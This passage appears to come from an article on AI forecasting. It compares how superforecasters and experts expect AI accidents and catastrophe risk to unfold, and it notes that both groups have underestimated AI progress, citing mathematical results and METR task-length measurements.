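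The superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts' view of AI. Their expectations of its importance rose about twice as much as the experts' did, and they now consider a deadly or very costly AI accident by 2050 slightly more likely than the experts do. They have no obvious reason to advertise AI, so their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the expectation of serious harm as an industry invention. Their agreement gives less support to fears of extinction, which they considered very unlikely when the institute asked them in 2022.

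Both groups have tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress. In 2023, researchers thought it would take 27 years before AI could solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts still gave AI only about a 30% chance of solving one by 2040. By late 2026, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

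The same thing happened on a smaller scale during the panel's spring survey. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a person. This was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

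An expert who underestimates how fast AI will improve may also underestimate how soon it could become dangerous. The panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe this century is five times as high if progress is rapid as it is if progress is slow.
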